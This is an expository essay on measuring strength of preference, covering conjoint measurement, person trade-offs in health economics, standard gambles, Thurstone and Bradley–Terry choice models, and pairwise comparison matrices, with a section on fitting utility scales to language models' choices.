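Suppose someone would rather receive a raincoat than a book. If they already own an umbrella, they may prefer the book, because the umbrella is a substitute for the raincoat and leaves it little to add. Owning a complement can instead make a good more valuable. Few people would choose an ink cartridge over a book, but someone who owns a printer might. In both cases the preference between two goods depends on a third good that the person has either way, which violates preferential independence.

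Suppose the umbrella is worth 10 by itself, the raincoat 8, the book 5, and the umbrella and raincoat together 12. Adding the separate values for the pair gives 18, which is 6 too high. A researcher who asked only about these two goods wouldn't notice the error. The person prefers both to the umbrella alone, the umbrella to the raincoat, and the raincoat to nothing, and a value of 18 for the pair fits that order as well as 12 does. The error shows up only when the researcher includes the book and finds that the person prefers the raincoat to the book, but would rather have the book if they already have the umbrella.

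The same definition works for attributes of a single item. Narens and Luce (1986) explain in *Measurement* that, with two attributes, independence means that if (a, p) ≽ (b, p) for one level p of the second attribute, then (a, q) ≽ (b, q) for every other level q, and likewise with the attributes exchanged. Suppose a person is comparing flats that come in three sizes and are a 10-, 20- or 30-minute walk from work, which makes nine flats and 36 pairs. If the person prefers large to medium and medium to small at one distance, and 10 minutes to 20 and 20 to 30 at one size, these four answers settle 27 of the pairs. They don't settle the other nine, in which one flat is larger and the other is closer.

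To settle those nine without asking, we would need a value for each size and a value for each distance that we could add together. Independence doesn't guarantee that such values exist. The table shows how one person ranks the nine flats, from 1 (best) to 9.

| | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Small | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Independence holds, because larger flats rank higher in every column and closer flats rank higher in every row. But no values for size and distance add up to this ranking. The person prefers the medium flat at 10 minutes to the large one at 20, and the small flat at 20 minutes to the medium one at 30. If values add, then

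medium + 10 minutes > large + 20 minutes,
small + 20 minutes > medium + 30 minutes.

When we add these inequalities, "medium" and "20 minutes" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

small + 10 minutes > large + 30 minutes.

The person ranks those two flats the other way round, fifth and sixth, and this ranking violates a condition called **double cancellation**. If we swap the two flats, suitable values exist, such as 6, 4 and 0 for the sizes and 8, 5 and 0 for the distances.

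The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that conditions of this kind are enough for additive values to exist, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved it from weaker assumptions in 1964. Narens and Luce list one sufficient set. The person's preferences must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy independence, the Thomsen condition (double cancellation for indifference), the Archimedean condition, and a version of solvability. Solvability here means that any flat can be matched exactly by adjusting one attribute. This theory, called conjoint measurement, gave psychologists another answer to the critics of the loudness scale, because the person only has to rank combinations.

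When three or more attributes matter to the person, independence can replace double cancellation, but it has to hold for every group of attributes, whatever the levels of the rest. Independence fails in the umbrella example because the preference between the raincoat and the book depends on the umbrella. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that using independence alone requires at least three solvable attributes, whereas using it with the Thomsen condition requires only two. An attribute such as "has a balcony" has only two levels, so it often won't count as solvable.

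If additive values exist and the attributes are rich enough, the only changes we can make to the values are to add a separate constant for each attribute and to multiply them all by the same positive number. We can therefore compare steps on different attributes, for example by saying that ten minutes less walking is worth as much as 15 extra square metres, but we can't say that one flat is twice as good as another.

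Merging values from two surveys requires another check, even if each survey's values add up perfectly. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation*, use midpoints for this check. Suppose a person's answers to one survey place a 60-square-metre flat midway in value between flats of 40 and 80 square metres, and their answers to the other place it midway between flats of 40 and 90. If the person prefers the 90-square-metre flat to the 80, no single scale can fit both surveys.

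Additive values also may not measure strength of preference. Someone might judge a flat by multiplying a score for size by a score for closeness to work. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so additive values can predict every choice between flats correctly. But an extra room would still add more to a flat near work than to one far away. To detect this difference, a researcher has to ask how strong the preferences are as well as how the flats rank.

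### Benefits to different people

Health researchers often use a **person trade-off**, in which they ask how many people would have to be helped in one way to do as much good as helping a given number in another. Suppose someone judges that saving 500 people who will be left blind is as good as saving 100 people who will return to full health. On a scale where death is worth 0 and full health is worth 1, researchers conclude that life with blindness is worth 100/500 = 0.2.

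Donald Patrick and his co-authors introduced the method in 1973, and health economists used it for decades before anyone worked out what it assumes. Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, imagine a planner who chooses between health policies, some of them risky, by maximising expected utility. People whose health doesn't change have no effect on the planner's choice. They then add three conditions:

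- **Marginality:** if every person has the same chance of each improvement under two 50–50 policies, the policies are equally good.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which person gets which improvement.
- **Additivity:** improvements can be joined end to end. Moving one person from fair to good health and another from poor to fair is as good as leaving the first in fair health and moving the second from poor to good.

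Marginality is what allows us to add benefits across people. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of curing both Ann and Bob and otherwise cures neither. Policy B cures one of them, with a coin toss to decide which. Each person has a 50% chance of a cure under both policies, so marginality makes A and B equally good. Write U for the planner's utility, with U(neither) = 0. Then

½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(Ann) + ½U(Bob),

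which simplifies to U(both) = U(Ann) + U(Bob). By anonymity, U(Ann) = U(Bob) if they get the same improvement, so curing m people is worth m times as much as curing one.

From marginality and anonymity, Doctor and colleagues derive their first theorem. If m people moving from state w to state x is as good as n people moving from y to z, then

U(w, x)/U(y, z) = n/m.

Here U(w, x) is the value of an *improvement*. No change has a value of zero, so U is a ratio scale, and we can use a ratio from one question for groups of any size. But we learn nothing about an improvement unless a chain of questions includes it.

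Their second theorem adds the additivity condition. The value of every improvement is then the difference between the values of two health states, U(w, x) = V(x) − V(w), where V is an interval scale. We can now infer the value of an improvement by subtraction. If moving someone from poor to good health is worth 1 and moving someone from fair to good is worth 0.3, then moving someone from poor to fair is worth 0.7. Moving ten people from poor to fair is therefore as good as moving seven from poor to good.

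Subtraction greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Ten health states, ranked from worst to best, allow 45 improvements. Finding the relative values of these improvements takes 44 trade-offs without additivity but only eight with it, because we can then set the worst state at 0 and the best at 1 and find values for just the other eight. Published tables of health-state values, including those for the global burden of disease in the 1990s, rely on this shortcut.

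Peter Ubel and his co-authors objected in 2000 that it ignores fairness. People may value moving someone from poor to fair health more than the size of the health gain would suggest, because that person is worse off. The first theorem allows this because it lets each improvement have any positive value. But it requires marginality, which excludes other concerns about fairness, such as wanting to make sure that somebody benefits.

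### Do people accept these conditions?

Doctor and colleagues tested the conditions with 113 students in the Netherlands and the United States. The students compared policies for two equally large groups of patients and could answer that the policies were equally good, as the conditions require.

The first test of marginality was like the choice about Ann and Bob, with groups moving from poor to good health. In the second, one group could move from fair to good and the other from poor to fair. About 40% of the students were indifferent in each test, and about 25% in both. A student who picked one of the three answers at random would be indifferent a third of the time in each test and a ninth of the time in both. So 40% in each test is only slightly above chance, but 25% in both is far enough above it that some students seem to have accepted marginality consistently.

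More of the others chose the policy certain to help one group than the policy that might help both or neither, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either test. For students who chose the certain benefit, helping the second group adds less once the first has been helped, just as a raincoat adds less for someone who already has an umbrella. Students who chose the other policy treat the groups as complements, perhaps because they want both to end up equally healthy.

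Additivity did worse. A majority of students preferred moving both groups up one step to moving the group in poor health up two, and far more chose this policy than the alternative (p < 0.001). Under either policy, one group ends in fair health and the other in good health, so the students seem to have cared about how many groups benefited. If benefits to different groups add, their preference means that

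U(fair, good) + U(poor, fair) > U(poor, good).

In the example above, moving someone from poor to fair health would then be worth more than 0.7, and subtraction would undervalue it.

The students might have failed the marginality tests because they didn't treat a 50% chance as half of a certainty. To check, the researchers used questions about numbers of lives saved to estimate the probability that each student did treat as half. The median was 0.50 and the mean 0.55. When the students repeated the first test using their own estimated probability, fewer were indifferent, and most now preferred the policy that could help both groups. The researchers treat this result cautiously because any errors in the earlier answers carry over into it.

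Thirty students had given exactly 0.50, so for them the repeated question was identical to the original. Six of them changed their answer, though none switched from one policy to the other. Slightly more than half of these 30 satisfied marginality in both tests.

Doctor and colleagues conclude that the common form of the method, which subtracts, is doubtful, and that the form that only takes ratios has limited support. I think their evidence against ratios is weaker than they suggest, because they treat marginality as necessary for the ratio formula when it is only sufficient. For example, a planner might add up the benefits of each policy and always choose the larger total when the outcomes are certain, but be cautious when they are not. This planner would rather cure one group for certain than take a 50% chance of curing both, which violates marginality. But every ordinary person trade-off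 would still give the right ratio, because it involves no risk. This defence doesn't work for subtraction, because the additivity question didn't involve risk either.

### Chained gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns outcomes that a person can't have together. For any options L, M and N and any probability p above zero,

L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

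Here pL + (1 − p)N is a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. N has the same probability on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the choice. This argument is more persuasive for gambles than for goods. An umbrella can make a raincoat redundant because a person can own both, but someone who wins L doesn't also get N.

If preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, each outcome has a utility, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. To measure the utilities, we ask the person which gamble that is. If B is as good as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, we can give A a utility of 1, C a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.8. Health economists call this method a **standard gamble**, and usually use full health as A and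 death as C.

Now suppose the person also says that D is as good as a 50% chance of B and otherwise C. We can infer how D compares with A:

1. D is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of C.
2. B is as good as an 80% chance of A, so independence lets us replace B in that gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.
3. The person now has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. We assume that they care only about these overall chances, not about the number of stages.
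4. By transitivity, D is as good as a 40% chance of A.

In general, if B is worth a chance p of A, and D is worth a chance q of B, then D is worth a chance pq of A. This is like multiplying "three times as good" by "four times as good", except that the person doesn't have to judge a ratio or have a natural zero in mind, because C serves as the zero. D's utility is half of B's only because we measured both from C, and a different bad outcome would change the ratio.

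Choices about money show how this inference can fail. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every chance divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. Predicting these people's second choice from their first would give the wrong answer.

Health researchers have a practical reason to chain gambles. Few people would accept any noticeable risk of death to avoid a minor or temporary illness, so a researcher might replace death with a moderately bad state and then value that state against death in another question. If the illness is as good as a chance r of full health and otherwise the moderate state, its utility should be

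r + (1 − r) × (utility of the moderate state).

Several studies since the 1980s have compared chained values with direct ones. The two generally agreed when the intermediate state replaced the *good* outcome, as B replaced A in the example of D, but the chained values were often higher when it replaced the *bad* outcome. Proposed explanations include how the questions describe the gambles, imprecise preferences, a strong dislike of losses when one option is certain, and how people weigh probabilities.

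A simple model of probability weighting can produce this whole pattern. Suppose a person treats every probability p as if it were p². A mild state has a true utility of 0.81 and a moderate state 0.36. The researcher interprets the person's answers without correcting for the weighting.

| Question | Person's answer | Utility the researcher infers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild state, directly | 90% chance of full health, otherwise death | 0.90 |
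| Moderate state, directly | 60% chance of full health, otherwise death | 0.60 |
| Moderate state, with the mild state as the good outcome | 67% chance of the mild state, otherwise death | 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60 |
| Mild state, with the moderate state as the bad outcome | 84% chance of full health, otherwise the moderate state | 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.94 |

The third answer matches the second, but only because squaring preserves products, as it did for judged ratios. Both values are well above the true 0.36. The fourth answer gives a higher value than the first, as in the studies. But squaring can't explain the choices about money, because it would affect the 80% and 20% chances of $4,000 in proportion, and real patterns of probability weighting are more complicated.

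So in health surveys it is safer to infer values by chaining through the good outcome, but agreement between chained and direct values doesn't show that either is correct.

### Does a gamble measure strength of preference?

Suppose someone obeys every axiom and says that B is as good as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. The axioms don't imply that B is four fifths of the way from C to A in value, which would make the person's preference for B over C four times as strong as their preference for A over B. The person may feel that B is exactly halfway between A and C but dislike risk so much that they won't give up B for a gamble with less than an 80% chance of A.

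A utility of 0.8 therefore reflects both how good B is and how the person feels about risk, and answers about gambles alone can't separate the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expected value people maximise.

Comparing strengths of preference directly, without gambles, also produces an interval scale. *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space* (Caldini, 2023) defines utility this way, following the economists Ragnar Frisch (1926) and Lloyd Shapley (1975). This scale puts the alternatives in the same order as the scale from gambles, but the spacing can differ. For example, three alternatives could score 0, 0.5 and 1 on this scale and 0, 0.8 and 1 on the one from gambles.

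Some people think the two scales must match, because a rational person's dislike of risk just reflects how strongly they prefer each outcome to the next. They may be right about rationality, but this is an extra assumption, which a researcher can test by measuring both scales. *Comparing increments in utility of health. An individual-based approach* describes a related test, in which people in the UK directly compared improvements that were equally large on an existing utility scale but began from different states of health. If people don't value such improvements equally, the difference between two utilities doesn't measure how much they value the change.

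Even two methods based on gambles can give different utilities. In *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) compared standard gambles, in which one option is certain, with questions in which both options are risky. Someone who satisfies the axioms should produce the same interval scale either way, but the results differed. Whether utilities from gambles match strengths of preference can therefore depend on which gambles are used.

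### Why expected utility doesn't add up bundles

Expected utility is a weighted sum, which makes it easy to suppose that utilities add in other ways too. Suppose a person's utility is 0 for no ice cream, 0.6 for vanilla, 0.7 for chocolate and 1 for both. A gamble with an equal chance of vanilla or chocolate has a utility of

½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65.

This follows from the axioms, but it doesn't follow that having both flavours is worth 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, which is more than this person's utility for both. The notation makes this mistake easy, because the plus sign in ½A + ½B joins two outcomes of which the person will get only one, and the halves are probabilities. "A + B" would have to mean a 100% chance of A and a 100% chance of B as alternatives, which makes no sense, and "2A" would mean a 200% chance of one serving, not two servings.

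The sum also depends on where we put the zero. Adding 1 to every utility changes none of the person's choices between gambles, but it raises the value of both flavours by 1 and the sum of the separate values by 2. So we first have to measure each bundle from "no ice cream", and then make the assumption that allowed us to add up benefits to Ann and Bob. The person would have to be indifferent between these two gambles:

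- a 50% chance of both flavours and a 50% chance of neither
- a 50% chance of vanilla and a 50% chance of chocolate

Each flavour has the same chance in both gambles. The person in the example prefers the second, with an expected utility of 0.65 against 0.5, because one serving gives them most of the benefit. They satisfy the independence axiom but violate marginality, so anyone adding utilities across a bundle should ask this question or one like it.

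A weaker condition, **utility independence**, is common in decision analysis. It requires that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of another. For example, someone who would accept a certain gamble on how long they live in good health should accept the same gamble in poor health. Preferential independence is the special case in which nothing is uncertain. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance*, show that if length of life T is utility independent of health Q, and utility varies continuously with T, then

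U(Q, T) = f(Q) × V(T) + g(Q),

where f is positive. If health makes no difference to someone with zero years to live, we can drop g, and utility is a product. This is the basis of the quality-adjusted life year, a standard measure in health policy that multiplies years of life by a score for their quality.

Suppose the value of a period of life is its health score multiplied by its length in years. If good health scores 1 and poor health scores 0.5, moving from poor to good health is worth 5 to someone with 10 years to live and 10 to someone with 20, so we can't find the value of better health once and add it to any length of life. We can add the logarithms of the health score and the number of years, and the sums rank every combination correctly. But ranking gambles by the expected value of those sums would get some of them wrong. Additive values for choices without risk therefore aren't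 necessarily additive utilities.

Direct tests of utility independence tend to be too favourable to it. If two gambles mention the same state of health, people may ignore it to simplify the question before considering whether it matters to them. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a test that makes this harder. The researcher finds lengths of life that are equally spaced in utility for one state of health, and then does the same for another. Suppose the steps from 10 to 14 years and from 14 to 20 are equally valuable in good health. If utility independence holds, they must also be equally valuable in poor health. If the second step has to end at 18 years to match the first in poor health, the person's attitude to extra years depends on their health, and we can't use gambles from one state to predict choices in the other.

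## Can strength be read from how often an item is chosen?

If someone chooses A over B 99 times in 100 and B over C only 55 times in 100, we might infer that they prefer A to B much more strongly than B to C. Statisticians use this idea to measure strength without ratings, trades or gambles. The respondent only says which item they prefer, and the strengths are calculated from how often their answers vary.

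### Turning frequencies into values

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the value a person sees in an item varies from moment to moment. When they compare A and B, each item's value at that moment is a random draw from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and they choose the item with the higher draw. Suppose the average values are u(A) and u(B), and the draws are independent and equally spread. The difference between the draws then also has a normal distribution, centred on u(A) − u(B). If we choose the unit so that this difference has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing A is

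p(A, B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength s instead:

p(A, B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)).

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In this model, the odds of choosing A over B are s(A)/s(B), where s is an item's strength. Multiplying these odds by the odds of choosing B over C cancels B's strength and leaves s(A)/s(C), the odds of choosing A over C.

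Suppose someone chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts odds of 12 to 1 for A over C, or 92.3%. In Thurstone's model, we add the differences that correspond to these frequencies, 0.674 for 75% and 0.842 for 80%. The total is 1.516, which gives 93.5% for A over C.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for multiplying odds. In one, we compare A with B and B with C once each. We rank A above C if A beats B and B beats C, rank C above A if both results are reversed, and otherwise draw no conclusion. The first outcome has probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% and the second 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, which again gives odds of 12 to 1 for A over C.

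The two models differ only in the shape of the noise. Replacing Thurstone's normal noise with Gumbel noise, which has slightly heavier tails, gives the Bradley–Terry model (Chen and Liu, 2026, *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*). The values are then the logarithms of the strengths. The table also includes Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values much more often.

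| p(A, B) and p(B, C) | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| 75% and 80% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| 90% and 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 94.9% |

Hamilton and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model usually fit data very similarly. But small differences in percentages can be large differences in odds. In the bottom row, the odds for A over C are 81 to 1 under Bradley–Terry, about 190 to 1 under Thurstone's model and about 19 to 1 with Cauchy noise. We can't tell which is right from the answers about A–B and B–C, because all three models fit any two percentages exactly. We would have to ask about A and C directly, and we would need thousands of answers to distinguish 92.3% from 93.5%.

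Odds of 12 to 1 describe how often the person chooses A over C, and don't mean that A is 12 times as good. Adding the same amount to every value changes none of the predictions, so the values have no natural zero and form at best an interval scale.

### What the models assume

Both models rely on three assumptions:

- The probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their values.
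- The noise is independent for each item and has the same spread for every pair.
- The other available options make no difference.

Under the first assumption, an obvious preference counts as a strong one. Almost anyone will take $101 over $100 every time, but the same person might choose one job over another only 75% of the time. The models would put the two sums further apart than the two jobs, though the person may care far more about which job they get.

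The second assumption fails when two items have a lot in common. The person in the earlier example chooses a trip to Paris half the time, whether the alternative is Rome or Rome plus $1. The models would therefore give both Rome trips the same value, but when choosing between those two, the person nearly always picks the one with the extra dollar. Whatever makes Rome appealing today makes both trips appealing, so the noise largely cancels out when the person compares them.

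We can drop the assumption that every item has the same spread, but then we can infer much less. If A is chosen over B 75% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the probability of choosing A over C could be anywhere between 75% and 100%, depending on the spreads.

The amount of noise also sets the unit of measurement. Suppose two people have the same average values, but one pays less attention, which doubles the spread of the noise. If the careful person chooses A over B 75% of the time, the careless person does so 63% of the time, and Thurstone's model puts A and B half as far apart for the careless person. We therefore can't compare the two people's gaps between A and B without knowing how noisy each person's choices are.

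The third assumption matters most when people choose from more than two options. Luce's choice axiom, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model, requires the relative odds of choosing A and B to stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee half the time. If we add a second coffee that is just like the first, the axiom implies that they will choose tea only a third of the time. But they would probably decide between tea and coffee first, and still choose tea half the time. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce himself expected such intermediate categories to affect complex choices.

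### Debreu's condition

Could frequencies measure differences in value even if we don't know the shape of the noise? Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define what this would require. There has to be a function u such that

p(A, B) ≥ p(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

This treats "more often chosen" as "more strongly preferred". Gérard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), gave conditions under which such a function exists. The main one is the **quadruple condition**:

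if p(A, B) ≥ p(C, D), then p(A, C) ≥ p(B, D).

This condition is necessary because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) rearranges to u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). Debreu's other conditions require that the probabilities vary continuously and that there are enough items to fill every gap between them. Together, the conditions fix the values except for the choice of zero and unit.

The trips violate the quadruple condition. Let A be Rome, C be Rome plus $1, and both B and D be Paris. The person chooses Rome over Paris as often as they choose Rome plus $1 over Paris, so the condition requires them to choose Rome over Rome plus $1 at least as often as Paris over itself, which counts as 50%. But they almost never choose Rome over Rome plus $1.

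Davidson and Marschak give the example of someone who always chooses 6 cents over 5 cents and always chooses $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 100%, so judging strength by frequency would make the two improvements equally large. Their theory therefore requires every probability to be strictly between 0 and 1. They quote an old saying in psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never", which makes the same exception.

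On a short list, the order of the probabilities determines the values only roughly, just as a ranking of strengths does. In the example with 75% and 80%, if we score A as 1 and C as 0, the order implies only that B scores between 1/2 and 1. B's exact score depends on the assumed shape of the noise. It is 0.558 under Bradley–Terry, 0.555 under Thurstone's model and 0.579 under Cauchy noise.

### When people disagree

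Researchers seldom ask one person to choose between the same two items, A and B, dozens of times. They usually pool answers from many people and treat the share who choose A as if it were one person's probability of choosing A. The strengths may then measure how much people agree rather than how strongly each person prefers one item to the other.

Suppose 99% of people prefer a $10.10 voucher to a $10.00 one, and 60% would rather live by the sea than in the mountains. Everyone finds the ten-cent difference trivial but feels strongly about where to live. Bradley–Terry gives strength differences of log 99 ≈ 4.6 for the vouchers and log 1.5 ≈ 0.4 for the homes, so ten cents appears to matter more than eleven times as much as the choice of home.

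Chen and Liu note that the same equation can describe one person who makes errors or a population whose members differ, so a good fit doesn't show which is the case. We can find out by asking each person the same question twice. If 60% choose the sea because everyone is unsure and picks it with 60% probability, two answers from the same person will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If people have stable preferences that differ, each person's two answers will nearly always match. Often both explanations are partly true. According to Chen and Liu, people repeat their choices between risky options about 75–85% of the time on average.

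The severity weights in the Dutch health survey came from pooled choices of this kind. When nearly all respondents agree on which of two people is healthier, the difference in health may be large, or it may be small but obvious.

Pooling can also make predictions about unasked pairs less accurate. Of the three voters from earlier whose rankings produce a cyclic majority, two prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, so the odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. Bradley–Terry then predicts odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, for A over C, but only one of the three voters prefers A to C.

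In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) discuss a study in which another team asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney. That team pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to help an algorithm prioritise patients. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that pooling partly undermines the reason for using the model, because the model represents one decision-maker with an imprecise sense of value.

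### When nobody makes mistakes

More consistent answers make strengths harder to measure. If a person always chooses A over B, the odds are infinite, and raising A's strength always improves the fit. Finite Bradley–Terry strengths exist only if, however we divide the items into two groups, the person has at least once chosen an item from each group over an item in the other. If we ask about each pair once, only answers that contain a cycle can meet this condition. All the information about strength therefore comes from reversals and cycles, which a perfectly consistent person's answers don't contain.

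Software usually returns numbers anyway. One common remedy is to penalise large values, for example by subtracting a multiple of half the sum of their squares from the log-likelihood, the standard measure of fit. The table shows the Bradley–Terry values under two sizes of penalty for a person who ranks five items, A to E, and answers all ten pairs in line with that ranking.

| Penalty multiple | A | B | C | D | E | Inferred odds of A over E |
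|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.97 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | −5.5 | about 60,000 to 1 |

The answers are the same in both rows, so the difference between 7 and 60,000 comes entirely from the penalty.

The nearly equal steps are also an artefact. A won four comparisons, B three, C two, D one and E none. Fitting often starts with every value at zero, which predicts two wins for each item, and then adjusts each value in proportion to how far the item's wins were above or below that prediction. The first adjustments are therefore proportional to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which are evenly spaced. A neural network trained only on the correct order of a list also produced values that rise in nearly equal steps.

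Someone who values the items at 100, 99, 98, 2 and 1 would get the same fitted values as someone who values them at 100, 50, 3, 2 and 1, as long as neither makes a mistake. Evenly spaced results from a very consistent respondent are therefore a warning sign, not evidence that the respondent's values are evenly spaced.

### When the fit overrules the answers

Even the fitted ranking can differ from what most of the answers indicate. Noothigattu and colleagues studied models in which the probability of a choice depends only on a difference in values, fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. They proved two reassuring results for a large class of these models, including Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry:

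- **Pareto efficiency:** if A beats B more often than it loses, and does better than B against every other item, the fit doesn't rank A below B.
- **Monotonicity:** an extra answer in favour of A over B never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other item.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models can contradict the majorities even when the majorities form a consistent ranking. Suppose A beats B by 3 answers to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities give the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, but both models put B first. B's 10-to-1 record makes C look weak, which makes A look weaker too, because A only narrowly beat C. They drew sets of choice shares for three items at random and kept only those in which the majorities formed a ranking. Bradley–Terry departed from that ranking in 16.6% of these sets and Thurstone's model in 17.8%. Such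 conflicts may be more or less common in real surveys.

Merging two surveys can also reverse a conclusion that both support. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats C by 6 to 4 in each survey, and the fit to each ranks A above C. But C beats B by 100 to 1 in the first survey, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. When the surveys are combined, both models rank C above B and B above A. The inference through B outweighs the 20 direct answers about A and C, even though 12 of them favour A. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible, and it is if the models' assumptions hold. In pooled data, however, the direct answers may be better evidence than the inference through B.

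### Predicting choices that were held out

One way to test a fitted scale is to hold out some pairs and see whether the scale predicts the choices between them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 large language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average and spread. They presented each pair in both orders because some language models kept choosing the option labelled "A" when they had no clear preference, and averaging over the two orders improved the predictions. The scales predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later fitted 28 such scales, and each predicted more than 85% of held-out choices correctly.

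These tests mostly check the order of the values. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it identified the option that the language model chose more often. Any values in the same order would have scored the same, so even 100% accuracy wouldn't show that the spacing between the values is right. A test of the spacing would compare percentages, for example by checking whether language models choose the favoured option about 92% of the time when the scale predicts 92%.

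Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models about every pair in four lists of 50 items, including jokes and moral dilemmas. They used the choice frequencies to test whether the choices came from one scale with independent, equally spread noise, and rejected that hypothesis in nearly all cases. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry scales predicted held-out choices better than a single scale, although in some cases the mixture put almost all its weight on one scale. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a single scale with independent, equally spread noise to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts.

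Giving each item its own spread, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can explain some of these violations but not all. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model that was asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If those are its usual choices, no set of average values can explain them, whatever the spreads.

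A researcher can measure how much someone values something, rather than just how often they choose it, by varying a quantity such as price. Suppose someone chooses between two flats that are identical except that one is closer to work, and we raise the closer flat's rent until they choose it half the time. If that happens when it costs $300 a month more, being closer is worth about $300 a month to them. Thurstone's model, Bradley–Terry and Cauchy noise all treat a 50% split as equal value, so this figure depends much less on the shape of the noise than a value inferred from a 75% or 92% split. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that recovering amounts of money from choices requires prices that vary and a model of how people choose. If the answers were pooled across people, $300 would only be the extra rent at which half the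 people choose the closer flat, and some of them might pay nothing extra to live closer.

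## How are missing values computed when answers conflict?

Researchers usually put ratio answers into a table called a **pairwise comparison matrix**. Each entry is how many times as good the row's item is as the column's. Every item therefore scores 1 against itself, and the entry for B against A is the reciprocal of the entry for A against B. If the person hasn't compared every pair, the matrix is incomplete. The matrix below contains the three conflicting answers about A, B and C, plus an item D that the person has compared only with C.

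| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 100 | ? |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 10 | ? |
| **C** | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | ? | ? | 1/3 | 1 |

We can compare A with D by going through C, which is worth 3 D's. But A is worth 100 C's according to the direct answer and 20 according to the chain through B, so A is worth either 300 D's or 60. We have to decide how to handle this conflict before we can compute the missing value.

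### Spreading the conflict over the answers

The most common method is logarithmic least squares. It chooses positive values v that make

[log(stated ratio of i to j) − log(v(i)/v(j))]²

as small as possible when added up over all the pairs that the person compared. Because of the logarithms, an answer that is twice too high counts as much as one that is twice too low.

In the example, the direct answer for A and C is 5 times the product of the other two answers. To make the three agree, we have to raise the ratios of A to B and B to C and lower the ratio of A to C, by factors that multiply to 5. The sum of squares is smallest when the factors are equal, so each answer absorbs the cube root of 5, about 1.71:

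- A to B rises from 2 to 3.42.
- B to C rises from 10 to 17.1.
- A to C falls from 100 to 58.5, which equals 3.42 × 17.1.

The answer about C and D isn't part of any loop, so it stays at 3. The missing entries are then 58.5 × 3 ≈ 175 for A against D and 17.1 × 3 ≈ 51 for B against D.

The compromise of 58.5 is proportionally closer to the direct answer of 100 than to the 20 implied by the chain through B. The chain contains two answers that could each be wrong, so least squares gives it half the weight of the direct answer. If several separate chains link two items, a chain of k answers gets 1/k of the weight of a direct answer.

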